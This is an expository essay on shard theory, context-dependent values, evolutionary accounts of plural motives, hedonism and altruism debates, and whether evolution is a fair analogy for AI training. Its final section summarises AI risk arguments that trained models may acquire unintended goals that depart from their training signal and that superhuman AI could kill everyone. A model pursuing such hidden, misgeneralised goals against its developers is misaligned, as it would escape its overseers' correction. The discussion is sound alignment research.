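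Suppose a child at a playground sees a juice pouch on a bench and a friend on the swings. The juice-shard has an activity of 3 and the friendship-shard has an activity of 2. Drinking on the bench would bring all of the juice but none of the friend's company, so its support is 3. Running to the swings without the juice has a support of 2. Carrying the juice to the swings would spill a little and use up some of the time with the friend, so say it brings 0.8 of the juice and 0.7 of the company. Its support is (0.8 × 3) + (0.7 × 2) = 3.8, the highest of the three, so the child carries the juice to the swings. If the pouch is instead inside a bag and the juice-shard's activity falls to 0.5, the three plans have supports of 0.5, 2 and 1.8, and the child runs to the swings without the juice.

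If the activities never changed, this would be the fixed weighted sum that represented weak plurality in the office robot. Shard theory adds that *a*ᵢ depends on context, but it gives very little detail about how.

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* gives a numerical example in which an imaginary agent has one shard that favours doughnuts and another that favours being thin. A doughnut in the room gives the doughnut-shard 10 bids, and a doughnut in an adjacent room gives it 5. A mirror gives the thinness-shard 10. Every other pairing of a context with a shard is worth 1. The proposal leaves open whether to add or multiply the bids when several of these contexts occur together, and the choice can change what the agent does. If there is a mirror in the room and a doughnut in each of two adjacent rooms, and every doughnut counts in full, addition gives the doughnut-shard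 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 bids and the thinness-shard 1 + 1 + 10 = 12, so the agent resists. Multiplication gives them 25 and 10, so the agent goes for a doughnut.

Under the proposal, such a model fails if no consistent rule from contexts to bids predicts the agent's behaviour. It also fails if the rule fits only by listing every situation with the move the agent made there, since describing the agent in terms of shards is then no shorter than listing its behaviour.

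### Habits, utility terms and subagents

The concept of a shard may not be new, since it is close to three older ideas. One test case for each idea helps show how a shard differs from it.

A habit produces a fixed action when its cue appears. A girl who sees her brother empty a juice pouch and put it back on the shelf will still grab it if she only has a habit of grabbing pouches. If she has the juice-shard of an older child, her world model predicts no juice, so the shard doesn't push her to grab it. The difference between a habit and a shard is one of degree, since Udell counts even a circuit that responds to a cue with a rote movement as a minimal shard.

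A term in a utility function has the same weight in every context. Udell describes people who carefully avoid the bar, yet binge once they are near alcohol. Fixed weights for drinking and sobriety would favour the same choice in both places, while a shard activated by alcohol can have more influence when alcohol is nearby. The example isn't decisive, because a single ranking can also account for circumstances, as the hiker's did for thirst. Shard theorists also disagree about how shards relate to utility functions. Udell regards shards as terms of a utility function, simplified enough for a brain to hold, and expects that perfect bargaining among them would look much like maximising the whole function. This is hard to reconcile with defining shards by their dependence on context.

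A subagent has its own goals and makes its own plans to reach them. For example, a dieter might give in to a doughnut if they stopped thinking about the bathroom scales, even though losing that thought has never yet led to a doughnut. A subagent could work this out and draw the dieter's attention away from the scales. A shard in Pope and Turner's sense has no planner of its own and only repeats influences that have worked before, so it should try this no more often than any other random move. Udell's large shards, however, can scheme against one another, which makes them hard to distinguish from subagents. An earlier subagent model also already included parts that act from habit and stay inactive most of the time, as its author pointed out.

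Turner's use of "value" causes a further difficulty because it covers any moment-to-moment influence on thought or action that past reward produced, not just ultimate motives. The pull toward the kitchen is a value in Turner's sense even if the child goes there only for the juice. A mind with a single ultimate motive could therefore contain many shards. To rule out that the child seeks juice only to serve such a motive, one would need a test like the one with the robot whose battery never runs down.

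### Why people help the child in front of them

Pope and Turner apply the theory to a familiar puzzle about altruism. Most people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would donate what those clothes cost to save a child on another continent.

In Pope and Turner's explanation, an innate circuit gives a reward for something crude, perhaps the sight of a smile. When an adult helps a lost child find its parents and the child smiles, the reward strengthens the decisions that led to the smile. Over time the adult comes to care about children's happiness and safety, which reliably accompanied smiles. Nearly all of these rewards came when the adult was face to face with a child, so the resulting shard is most active when a child is in view, less active when the adult only knows that a particular child exists, and weaker still at the thought that people are suffering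 somewhere. Pope and Turner prefer this to the evolutionary explanation that our ancestors lived in small groups and had reason to help their neighbours, because they doubt that genes could attach concern to a learned concept such as "neighbour".

So far, this explanation only fits a fact that everybody already knew. The evolutionary explanation fits it too, and so does the suggestion that people fear being blamed for walking past a drowning child. Worse, this explanation could fit any pattern of concern, because one can always infer whatever rewards would have produced it. If someone gives half their income to distant strangers, for example, one could infer that they must have had rewarding experiences with distant strangers.

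Defenders deny that a shard can explain any behaviour whatsoever, since a shard should be most active in situations like those where rewards strengthened it. That constrains the theory if somebody checks the history of rewards independently. Suppose a hospital randomly assigned trainees to help sick children either by telephone or at the bedside, and both groups received thanks and good news equally often. Shard theory predicts that the telephone group would later show a smaller gap between its concern for nearby and distant children. The ancestral story gives no reason to expect a difference between the groups. The same defenders concede, though, that a suitable history could produce almost any arrangement of values, and they recommend testing the theory's assumptions about the brain instead. Pope and Turner therefore have a possible mechanism for the drowning child case and the outline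 of a prediction, but their explanation as it stands does little more than redescribe the behaviour, because it infers the history of rewards without measuring it.

### The argument from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejects the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. He sees shard theory as a new version of the blank slate, the view that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and researchers have also found genetic influence on religious belief, moral intuitions and tastes in food. Sharing a childhood home typically makes much less difference than people expect.

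*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 0.4 for political values describes variation across the population, not the share of any one person's politics that comes from genes. It also doesn't show how genes affect those values, and Turner relies on this in his reply. He notes that mathematical skill is heritable, even though circuits for algebra had little opportunity to evolve. Genes could instead adjust the settings of a general learning process, such as how fast some region of the cortex learns or how its neurons connect before learning starts. Turner expects similar explanations for heritable values.

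Genes could also adjust the rewards. Take two babies with identical untrained cortices and no preference between new toys and familiar people. One has innate circuits that give a reward of 1.2 for new toys and 1.0 for people, and the other has the reverse, so the average reward is 1.1 for both. With a learning rate of 1, the formula for the average change gives an increase of 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.1) = 0.05 per step in the first baby's logit for new toys and an equal decrease in its logit for people. The second baby's logits move the other way, so the two babies end up with different tastes. An identical twin of either baby, raised elsewhere with similar toys and people, would develop the same taste, which would make the taste heritable even though neither baby was born with it.

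Miller notes that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thinks shard theory implies that it should fall, because genes would have their effect before birth and experience would shape intelligence afterwards. Pope replies that the reward system keeps acting throughout life. An untrained reinforcement learner behaves randomly whatever its reward function is, and the reward function affects its behaviour only as training proceeds. Some reward circuits may also mature late, as those for sex seem to do at puberty.

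Miller objects more generally that if genes can't specify a fear of death because they can't locate the concept in a finished brain, then they couldn't specify a heart or a retina either, since evolution never copies a finished organ's design back into the genome. But the comparison misses the difficulty, because a heart grows in a predictable place from predictable tissue, whereas a learned concept may end up anywhere. Pope adds that the original argument limits how genes can influence values but doesn't deny that they do.

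Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, defends two supposedly contradictory claims in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. The first is that genes predict personality well and upbringing within the normal range matters little. The second is that beliefs, goals and preferences develop by reinforcement learning within a lifetime, from a randomly initialised start.

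Heritability therefore doesn't refute learning from scratch, but it does count against the idea that the innate rewards are few and crude. If genes shape sexual jealousy, fussiness about food and obedience to authority through rewards, the reward system may need considerable structure, and more of the variety in human values would come from the variety of rewards. Pope thinks genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait and expects shard theory to rule out only extreme genetic determinism. If so, the theory is compatible with a wide range of heritability estimates, and moderate ones give it little support.

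### Old ideas and deliberate reasoning

One reviewer of Pope and Turner's essay agreed with most of its claims but thought that almost none of the true ones were original. Researchers had described them before, mainly in work on predictive processing (the view that the brain is chiefly a prediction machine) and in models of the mind as many agents. The reviewer thought the new claims, such as the claim that human values are inaccessible to the genome, were confused. New names for old ideas also made it harder for readers to find the earlier research.

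Another reader gave a good example of an old idea, from research on the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Regions of its brain each handle one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing. Each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, and the signal is stronger when the surroundings suit the behaviour. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, block every behaviour by default and release only the one with the strongest signal. Neuroscientists call these signals bids. The reader took this as support for shard theory, which is reasonable, since an unoriginal claim is no less likely to be true. But the lamprey selects one behaviour and suppresses the others, so it isn't evidence for bidding that produces a plan partly satisfying two shards, as when the child carries juice to the swings.

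Turner rejects the suggestion that shard theory merely repeats the common view of neural networks as bundles of shortcuts. He is interested in how simple responses combine into intelligent behaviour, and how rewards build up those responses in the process.

Other critics doubt that the account fits deliberate thought. Conditioning, the gradual learning of responses through reward and punishment, is only one of several kinds of human learning. People can reach for a juice box from conditioning alone, with no conscious idea that they like juice. But they also learn a lot by imitation and from what others tell them, so they can act on ideas that they didn't learn through rewards of their own. Similarly, a bright wrapper can draw a person's attention involuntarily, but a person can also deliberately pay attention to a dull lecture because of a goal.

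Shard theorists can accommodate much of this. Self-supervised learning lets a child learn from a neighbour's remark that a café sells juice, and the existing juice-shard can then make the child more likely to go there, even if they have never visited it. A harder case is someone who reads an argument about animal suffering and stops eating meat the same day, before any reward has strengthened the refusal of meat. The natural reply is that the argument activated shards the reader already had, perhaps for kindness to animals or for consistency. Udell likewise describes moral philosophy as a search for one rule that satisfies every shard within its own domain. The reply may be right, but it raises the same problem as the drowning child example, because after any change of mind one can always claim that a suitable shard was already there.

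Udell also admits that the theory doesn't fully explain how people get better with age at recognising which of their past decisions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any punishment. The innate circuits that assign credit are supposed to be too simple to use that kind of understanding. He tentatively suggests that shards learn to influence what the brain's prediction system trains on, for instance by keeping certain thoughts out of mind, though he calls this underexplained.

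### The missing definition

Shard theory is hard to test largely because it lacks a mathematical definition of a shard. The informal definition, "a context-activated computation that grew from similar past rewards", doesn't specify how similar the rewards must be, where one shard stops and another begins, or how to find a shard in a given network. Turner moved from theory to experiments partly for this reason, hoping that studying a network trained to solve mazes would lead to a more mechanistic definition.

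The closest formal work comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which likelier outcomes are the ones it favours. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives high probability to seeing itself pet one. Several subagents combine into one agent by *logarithmic pooling*:

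$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here *P*ᵢ(*o*) is the probability that subagent *i* assigns to outcome *o*, the weights βᵢ sum to 1, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the result is close to the bidding formula with fixed weights.

Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent gains by joining. They score an outcome for a subagent by the logarithm of the probability the subagent gave it, and compare the average score before and after pooling. The playground child might have two subagents. One gives 90% to juice with the friend, 8% to juice alone and 2% to the friend alone, and the other has the last two figures swapped. Pooling them equally gives about 92%, 4% and 4%. Each subagent's average score rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool puts more weight on the outcome they both like best. Lee and colleagues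 prove that subagents can't all gain when there are only two outcomes, because more of what one favours means less for the other. They also can't all gain under linear pooling, which amounts to picking one subagent at random and letting it decide.

These results give the idea of a coalition inside one network an exact meaning, but they don't define shards. Lee and colleagues analyse a single moment and omit the preceding context from their notation. A theory of shards would have to let the weights or the distributions vary with context and derive that variation from past rewards.

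*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes context explicit. It describes an agent's values as ten numbers, one for each basic value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The current situation and the agent's memories determine how active each value is, and the agent's action depends on both the context and these activations. The activations resemble the *a*ᵢ(*c*) of the bidding formula, except that the ten values come from Schwartz's list, whereas shards are supposed to form from whatever earned reward. Nobody seems to have published a definition that includes context, how bids are combined, and the history of rewards.

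*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides some related evidence from inside language models. It compares how a model expresses values by default with how it expresses the same values when prompted to. Some neurons contribute to both kinds of expression and others to only one. The shared neurons causally affect which values the model expresses, and the shared directions in its internal activity reproduce Schwartz's circular arrangement of basic values. So a model can express one value through partly different mechanisms in different circumstances, as a shard theorist would expect. However, the paper doesn't trace any of these neurons to particular past rewards, and without that link there is no reason to call them shards.

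## Evolution as an example of one measure producing many motives

In human evolution, the single measure is *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is how far an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Natural selection favours whatever raises this fitness, yet people want food, sex, friends, status, beauty and fairness, and they seem to want these for their own sake.

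The example combines the claim that people don't pursue fitness, which is fairly easy to show, with the claim that they have several ultimate motives. The second claim is much harder to show, because people might want food, friends and other things only for the pleasure these bring.

### What selection measures

Inclusive fitness gives relatives' offspring less weight than one's own, so a full sister's children count half as much. If a gene variant leads a woman to have one fewer child and to help her sister raise three more, the net effect is −1 + (0.5 × 3) = +0.5, and the variant spreads.

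Symons (1990) stresses in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that fitness doesn't belong to individuals, so it also isn't a count of the children somebody happens to have. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, her inherited design was no worse than her sister's. Selection occurs when a design reproduces more than the alternatives *because* of how it differs from them.

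Fitness is only approximately a single measure. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, note that the genes in a body don't all reach the next generation by the same route, so no single outcome is best for all of them. For example, the genes in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, normally pass only from mothers to children. A mitochondrial variant that helped daughters at the expense of sons could therefore spread while harming most of the other genes in the same body. But most genes share a route, so treating fitness as a single measure is usually reasonable.

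### Why a trait spread and what its bearer wants

Suppose Susan salts her eggs. To explain this, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, when our ancestors lived by foraging. They think it is wrong to ask how salting her eggs increases Susan's fitness. The ancestral need may explain why a liking for salt spread, but Susan salts her eggs because she likes salt, and she would probably still like it if her doctor told her to eat less.

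Tooby and Cosmides therefore call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An *adaptation* is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a recurring problem for an organism's ancestors. Some adaptations make organisms pursue goals, but Tooby and Cosmides expect these to be goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

The difference shows when the environment changes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) discuss a mechanism that seems to protect people from incest. It uses close contact during the first several years of life as a sign that two children are related, and later dampens sexual interest between them. This sign was reliable among foragers, because children who grew up that closely were usually kin. But on Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another,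 although they would have been suitable partners.

The kibbutz separated relatedness from its usual sign, much as the two doors separated cans from score for the office robot, and people's feelings followed the sign. A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would have to look for some hidden benefit, perhaps that strangers make more manageable partners because they are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy. Tooby and Cosmides complain that one can always construct such an account by adding circumstances until the behaviour looks beneficial. The utility functions that fit any history of behaviour have the same problem.

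A chess program maximises its chance of winning by executing instructions, so it is fair to criticise the slogan for treating executing and maximising as alternatives. But the two kinds of system still differ in how they respond when their usual means stop working. If the rules of chess changed so that losing one's queen was an advantage, a program that searched ahead under the new rules would start giving its queen away. People raised on a kibbutz could easily find out who their relatives were, but their feelings didn't adjust in this way.

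Tooby and Cosmides also suggest that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, which seems too strong. Someone who has studied genetics can set out to leave as many descendants as possible and make sensible, if imperfect, plans for doing so. If such a goal is possible, something else must explain why people aren't born with it.

### Why selection did not make fitness a goal

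Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, offers an explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He accepts that a creature could in principle care only about its inclusive fitness. Such a creature would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they became bad for its fitness. It would eat because it knew that starved animals leave no offspring, so it wouldn't need a separate hunger drive.

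One obstacle was that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. Eating sugary food in autumn lets an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, but no early animal could work that out. Selection instead produced brains in which sugar was rewarding, so the animal only had to learn where to find it. Each such reward came soon after the behaviour it strengthened and was correlated with reproduction only over the long run.

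When our ancestors became able to plan, they used the new ability to get what they already found rewarding. This required a fairly small change to the brain. Replacing all the old rewards with a single goal, and supplying the knowledge needed to pursue it, would have required a complete redesign. Selection, unlike a programmer, can't rewrite a whole system at once, because it works by accumulating modifications to what already exists.

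Fitness is also a very abstract concept. It depends on sharing the gene variants that differ between members of your own species, which is why a sister is one-half related to you. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees share about 95% of your genes, but that kind of sharing doesn't count. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists have understood some major causes of reproductive success, such as returning favours, for only a few decades. A creature that had fitness as its goal but lacked this knowledge would have pursued it very badly.

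Nobody can rerun history to test this explanation, which also makes the outcome depend on particular circumstances. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might produce real fitness-maximisers. If so, people have many motives partly because selection hasn't had long to act on creatures that can plan. The explanation gives no reason to expect the same result from a process that starts with capable planners or can redesign them freely.

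Like shard theory's account of human development, the explanation starts from several innate rewards, here including rewards for food, nests and allies. Both accounts therefore leave open whether the brain combines these rewards into a single number.

*The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, extends the account to love, friendship and beauty, and describes the fitness criterion as having "shattered into a thousand values". Friendship is a useful test because some people have died for their friends, which looks like a poor way to spread genes. Yudkowsky replies that people can often tell true friends from fair-weather ones and give true friendship only to those who return it. Somebody with many true friends is more formidable than somebody with many convenient allies, so a tendency towards real devotion could spread even though it is occasionally fatal.

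The account is more speculative for other motives. The essay suggests that people find flowers beautiful because healthy flowers were a sign of fertile land. It traces Gandhi's concern for all humanity to a mixture of empathy, a sense of fairness and a human capacity for moral argument, and has an imaginary sceptic object that this could explain any behaviour. The objection is fair, and it also applies to shard theory's account of the drowning child. But the evolutionary example doesn't require every motive to have had its own advantage. Tooby and Cosmides count by-products of adaptations and random effects among the outcomes of evolution, so a love of music, for example, could be a side effect of abilities that spread for other reasons and still be something people want other than fitness.

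### The optimal reward problem

Yudkowsky's argument that limited brains do better with nearby rewards can be tested in simulation. Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote the "Reward is Enough" paper, did so with two colleagues. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two numbers that most work on reinforcement learning treats as one. *Fitness* is the score by which a designer, or evolution, judges an agent's whole life. *Reward* is what the agent learns from while it lives. The *optimal reward* is the reward function that gives the agent the highest fitness on average:

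$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

- $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the designer can choose from.
- *h* is the history of one agent's life, as it learns from reward function *r* in an environment drawn at random.
- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, a single number.

The experiments show that fitness itself, though the obvious choice of reward, can be a poor one for an agent that has limited time to learn about its world.

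In the hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, which barriers divide into four connected rooms. Throughout its life, one corner has food and another has water, but these corners differ from one agent's life to the next. Eating makes the agent not hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. To keep eating, the agent has to travel back and forth between the two corners.

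The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so a reward function was a table of four numbers between −1 and 1. They tried 3,240 such tables, and this one gave the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
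| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 at every step when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. (The bottom row looks odd, but the difference between its two numbers can't affect the agent's choices. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and chance decides whether thirst returns on the next step, so a meal is simply worth 0.55 on average.)

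Singh and colleagues compared this table with rewards that track fitness alone, giving one number for being fed and another for being hungry. Many tables did better than the best of these fitness-only rewards, and every one of those tables penalised thirst. The simplest choice, a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise, did very badly. The researchers suggest this is because it contains no negative numbers. The agent's estimates start close to zero, so small penalties make the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which encourages it to explore.

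The penalty for thirst helps because it arrives quickly. Q-learning passes information back one step at a time, so it takes many trips before the reward from a meal teaches the agent that drinking was worthwhile. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, which spares the agent about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in penalties.

The size of the penalty also matters, and performance peaked at 0.04. To see why a large penalty does harm, suppose the water and food are five steps apart and every move succeeds. An agent that has just drunk reaches the food without getting thirsty 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, and can then eat ten meals on average before it has to go back. That is about 5.9 meals per trip, worth 5.9 × 0.55 = 3.2 in reward. Under the best table, ten steps of walking reduce the reward by at most 0.5, so the trip is well worth making. But if the penalty were 1 per step for being hungry and thirsty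 and zero for being hungry alone, the agent would lose 5 on the thirsty walk back, and it would earn more reward by staying at the water and never eating. Some tables in the experiment had this effect, producing agents that were rarely thirsty but ate too little.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was hidden in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the agent did until then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward spent the foodless period opening boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared, while agents whose reward tracked fitness still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

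A designer who cares only about one measure can have good reason to reward something else. But if the food in the first experiment disappeared, the most rewarding behaviour would be to stay at the water and keep drinking, which would earn no fitness.

However, the advantage of a separate reward for water comes from the agent's limits. An agent that already knew its world and planned perfectly would do just as well with fitness as its only reward. More experience and better planning should therefore reduce the advantage, which fits Yudkowsky's view that many rewards suited brains that couldn't look far ahead.

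The experiment also doesn't establish that the agent has several ultimate motives. The agent still learns from one number, and a fixed table determines how hunger trades off against thirst, so the reward is at most weakly plural. The form of the reward also doesn't settle what the agent comes to want, for the reasons Turner gives about reward in general.

### Pleasure as the only motive

People could still have a single goal, even though it isn't fitness. The best-known candidate is *hedonism*, which holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue against it on evolutionary grounds in *Unto Others* (1998), concluding that natural selection "is unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives". In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), Stich sets out their argument in detail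 and rejects it.

Sober and Wilson distinguish two meanings of altruism. In biology, an organism is altruistic if it lowers its own fitness and raises another's, which even a plant can do. A person is *psychologically* altruistic if they have an ultimate desire for someone else's welfare. A mother who wants her child to be well for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist, even though caring for the child raises her fitness.

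Sober and Wilson ask how selection could have made human parents look after their children. A parent could want the child's welfare as an end in itself. A hedonist parent could want only pleasure, but feel good when the child does well and bad when it does badly. Or a parent could have both motives, which Sober and Wilson think is the most likely outcome. They see no reason to think that an altruistic design would have been less available to selection than a hedonistic one or would have used more energy, so they base their argument on which design would more reliably produce parental care.

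Part of the case is that, for a hedonist parent, the belief that the child is in trouble has to cause enough distress to outweigh the pleasures of ice cream or a massage. Stich replies that selection has produced similar links between belief and feeling elsewhere. Seeing a tiger causes much more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could have given people an ultimate desire to avoid danger instead of fear, but it didn't. Stich adds a point from the philosopher Edouard Machery, that an altruist also has many desires, and something has to ensure that the desire to help the child usually outweighs the others.

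Sober and Wilson's argument for plural motives in particular is that two routes to helping are safer than one. If a parent's distress fails to prompt help, direct concern for the child may still do so. Suppose each route fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both routes fail together only 1% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, both fail 10% of the time, and the second route adds nothing. In general, with a correlation of ρ between the failures,

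$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

The two routes are likely to be somewhat correlated, because both start from the belief that the child needs help. A parent who sleeps through the crying won't be moved to help by either distress or concern.

Stich objects that backups use up resources. People have only one heart and one liver, though many die when one of them fails. Whether a second motive is worth having depends on numbers that Sober and Wilson don't supply. Suppose a parent whose help fails loses half its expected offspring. If the parent has one motive, which fails 10% of the time, the average loss is 5%. A second motive that fails independently at the same rate cuts this to 0.5%, so it is worth having even if the extra food and brain tissue it requires reduce the parent's offspring by 3%. If the two motives' failures have a correlation of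 0.5, the loss falls only to 2.75%, which is too small an improvement to make up for the 3%.

The backup also needn't be a second ultimate motive. Stich describes two kinds of hedonist parent, one who wants to end the distress they feel now and one who wants to avoid feeling bad later. A parent could have both desires and still ultimately care only about their own feelings. The argument from redundancy therefore supports several routes to helping, but not necessarily several ultimate motives.

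Stich takes Sober and Wilson's remaining argument more seriously. A hedonist parent helps because of a belief, such as "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad", and that belief can change. A parent who helps repeatedly and feels no better may conclude that helping doesn't work, and stop. A parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare doesn't depend on such a belief. Stich calls this argument powerful and original, but notes that a disappointed parent might instead decide they had chosen the wrong way to help.

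He answers that the crucial belief might be one of the mind's belief-like states that evidence barely affects, rather than an ordinary belief. The grammatical rules a person follows when speaking are one example, since holding a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how anyone talks. If "I will feel bad unless I help" were fixed in the same way, a hedonist parent would be as reliable as an altruistic one, and selection would not favor either for reliability.

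This blocks Sober and Wilson's inference, but it makes hedonism somewhat less useful as a prediction. If an ordinary hedonist were offered a pill that would remove all guilt and worry about their child, and believed it would work, they might take it and leave the child to cry. A parent with the fixed state would still feel compelled to help, whatever they believed about the pill. That parent has one ultimate desire by Stich's definition, but in this situation behaves just as if they had two.

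### Later replies

Armin Schulz has tried to resolve this impasse. In a 2013 talk abstract, *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, he writes that the problem is that egoistic minds can evolve to behave like altruistic ones. If the two behave alike, we can't use reliability to decide between them. Schulz (2016) instead compares their cognitive efficiency, or how much mental work each requires, and argues that organisms often face pressure to move away from purely egoistic motivation.

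The example of the hedonist parent shows why efficiency could matter. To decide to help, this parent must combine a desire for pleasure with an assumption about how helping will feel, while an altruist starts from the desire to help. If the parent can't revise this assumption, it stays reliable, but the extra step remains. The efficiency argument improves on the redundancy argument because a second hedonist route would add mental work. Still, the pressure Schulz describes is frequent but not universal, and the reduction in mental work has to outweigh any disadvantages of the change.

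The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a related proposal by Schulz and Gualtiero Piccinini about learning within a lifetime. They hold that reward-based learning can produce new desires as well as new behaviour, including ultimate desires for another's welfare. A child rewarded for kindness might come to want other people to be happy, and not just to want the reward. Piccinini and Schulz say such a desire has a selfish source, because the child acquired it by benefiting from it, but they still count it as a form of altruism. Their proposal extends to learning the distinction between why a trait spread and what its bearer wants. It allows for ultimate motives that come from reward but aren't about reward, though it doesn't show how often learners acquire them.

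Stich has since questioned the search for an evolutionary explanation of psychological altruism. In a 2013 talk, he said the search may be premature when it is far from clear that psychological altruism exists. In a later paper, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, he argues that even if some or all human groups do have it, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation. People might, for example, acquire a concern for strangers along with the norms of their culture. In that case, part of the variety in human motives would come from culture rather than from selection on a single measure.

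### A counterexample without a rate

Even if hedonism is true, human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that selecting for a measure always produces something that pursues that measure, because a person who wants only pleasure still isn't pursuing fitness. For example, people who use contraception because they want sex but not children are choosing against the measure that shaped their desires, and most of them know it.

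Evolution is limited evidence of how often selection on one measure produces several motives. None of the millions of species it has produced is known to have fitness as its inborn goal, but those species aren't independent trials. They all came from the same slow process of modifying existing designs, and none of them had a concept of fitness until humans developed one very recently. If Yudkowsky is right that these conditions kept fitness from becoming a goal, the relevant evidence would have to come from learners that can represent the measure and plan for it while selection or training is still shaping what they want.

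## Whether evolution is a good comparison for training

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses human evolution as a warning about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that superhuman AI will kill everyone. Developers train a model by adjusting it to lower its score on a *loss function*, a formula that measures its errors. Yudkowsky argues that a model need not represent that function internally, or pursue it in new surroundings, however hard developers train on it and however exact it is. Natural selection applied a simple criterion, fitness, to our ancestors for a very long time, yet people don't pursue it. He writes that this "is what happened in the only case we know about".

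*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the comparison central to its case. Soares has said elsewhere that he expects trained minds to value an odd, specific assortment of things that happened to accompany the training signal. His example is that people have complicated tastes in food, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted, rather than a preference for whatever they believe improves their evolutionary fitness. Like shard theorists, he therefore predicts plural values, but he finds the prospect much more alarming than they do.

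The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a fictional dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir says evolution disproves the idea that training on a reward yields an agent that pursues that reward. Simplicia agrees and calls the idea "really dumb". They disagree about whether anyone can predict the values that training produces. Simplicia thinks that aliens who watched our ancestors could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir replies that sane aliens could have, but that Simplicia can't do the same for language models.

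Yudkowsky expects surprises because training corrects beliefs and values differently. If a model has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. If it has a value that fits the loss function on every training case but departs from it elsewhere, training has no error to correct. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can infer a model's values from its loss function. But the reasoning applies equally to one unintended goal and to twenty, so it doesn't favour plural values over a single wrong one.

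Simplicia answers that selection gave our ancestors very little guidance, because it only measured which gene variants spread. Developers can supply as much guidance as they like. A language model first learns to predict text from billions of examples, each with a right answer, which leaves much less room for odd drives. This is a real difference, but it mostly concerns learning from text. Reinforcement learning with one score at the end of a long task is closer to selection, and Doomimir points out that developers apply it right after the text training. (Simplicia notes that they often add a penalty for straying far from what the model learned from text.)

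### What selection acted on

Quintin Pope, who co-wrote shard theory, thinks evolution is mostly the wrong place to look. Selection never acted on anybody's values directly. It acted on genes, which set up a learning process and a set of reward circuits, and each person's values then grew out of these in a particular environment. Pope argues that once we know the learning process *L*, the rewards *R* and the environment *E*, the history of selection *S* tells us nothing more about a person's values *V*:

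$$P(V \mid L, R, E, S) = P(V \mid L, R, E)$$

Suppose a laboratory could build a baby atom by atom, with the same brain as an ordinary baby, and that the baby was raised in the same home. We would expect it to develop the same values as the ordinary baby, even though it had no ancestors.

Pope therefore prefers to compare AI training with what a person learns in one lifetime. Training changes a network's weights directly, much as learning changes a brain's circuits, whereas selection works through a genome, which has far fewer adjustable parts than a network or a brain. Lifetimes also provide more evidence, because billions of people have each grown up with slightly different rewards and surroundings, while humans evolved only once, under pressures that nobody can now measure well.

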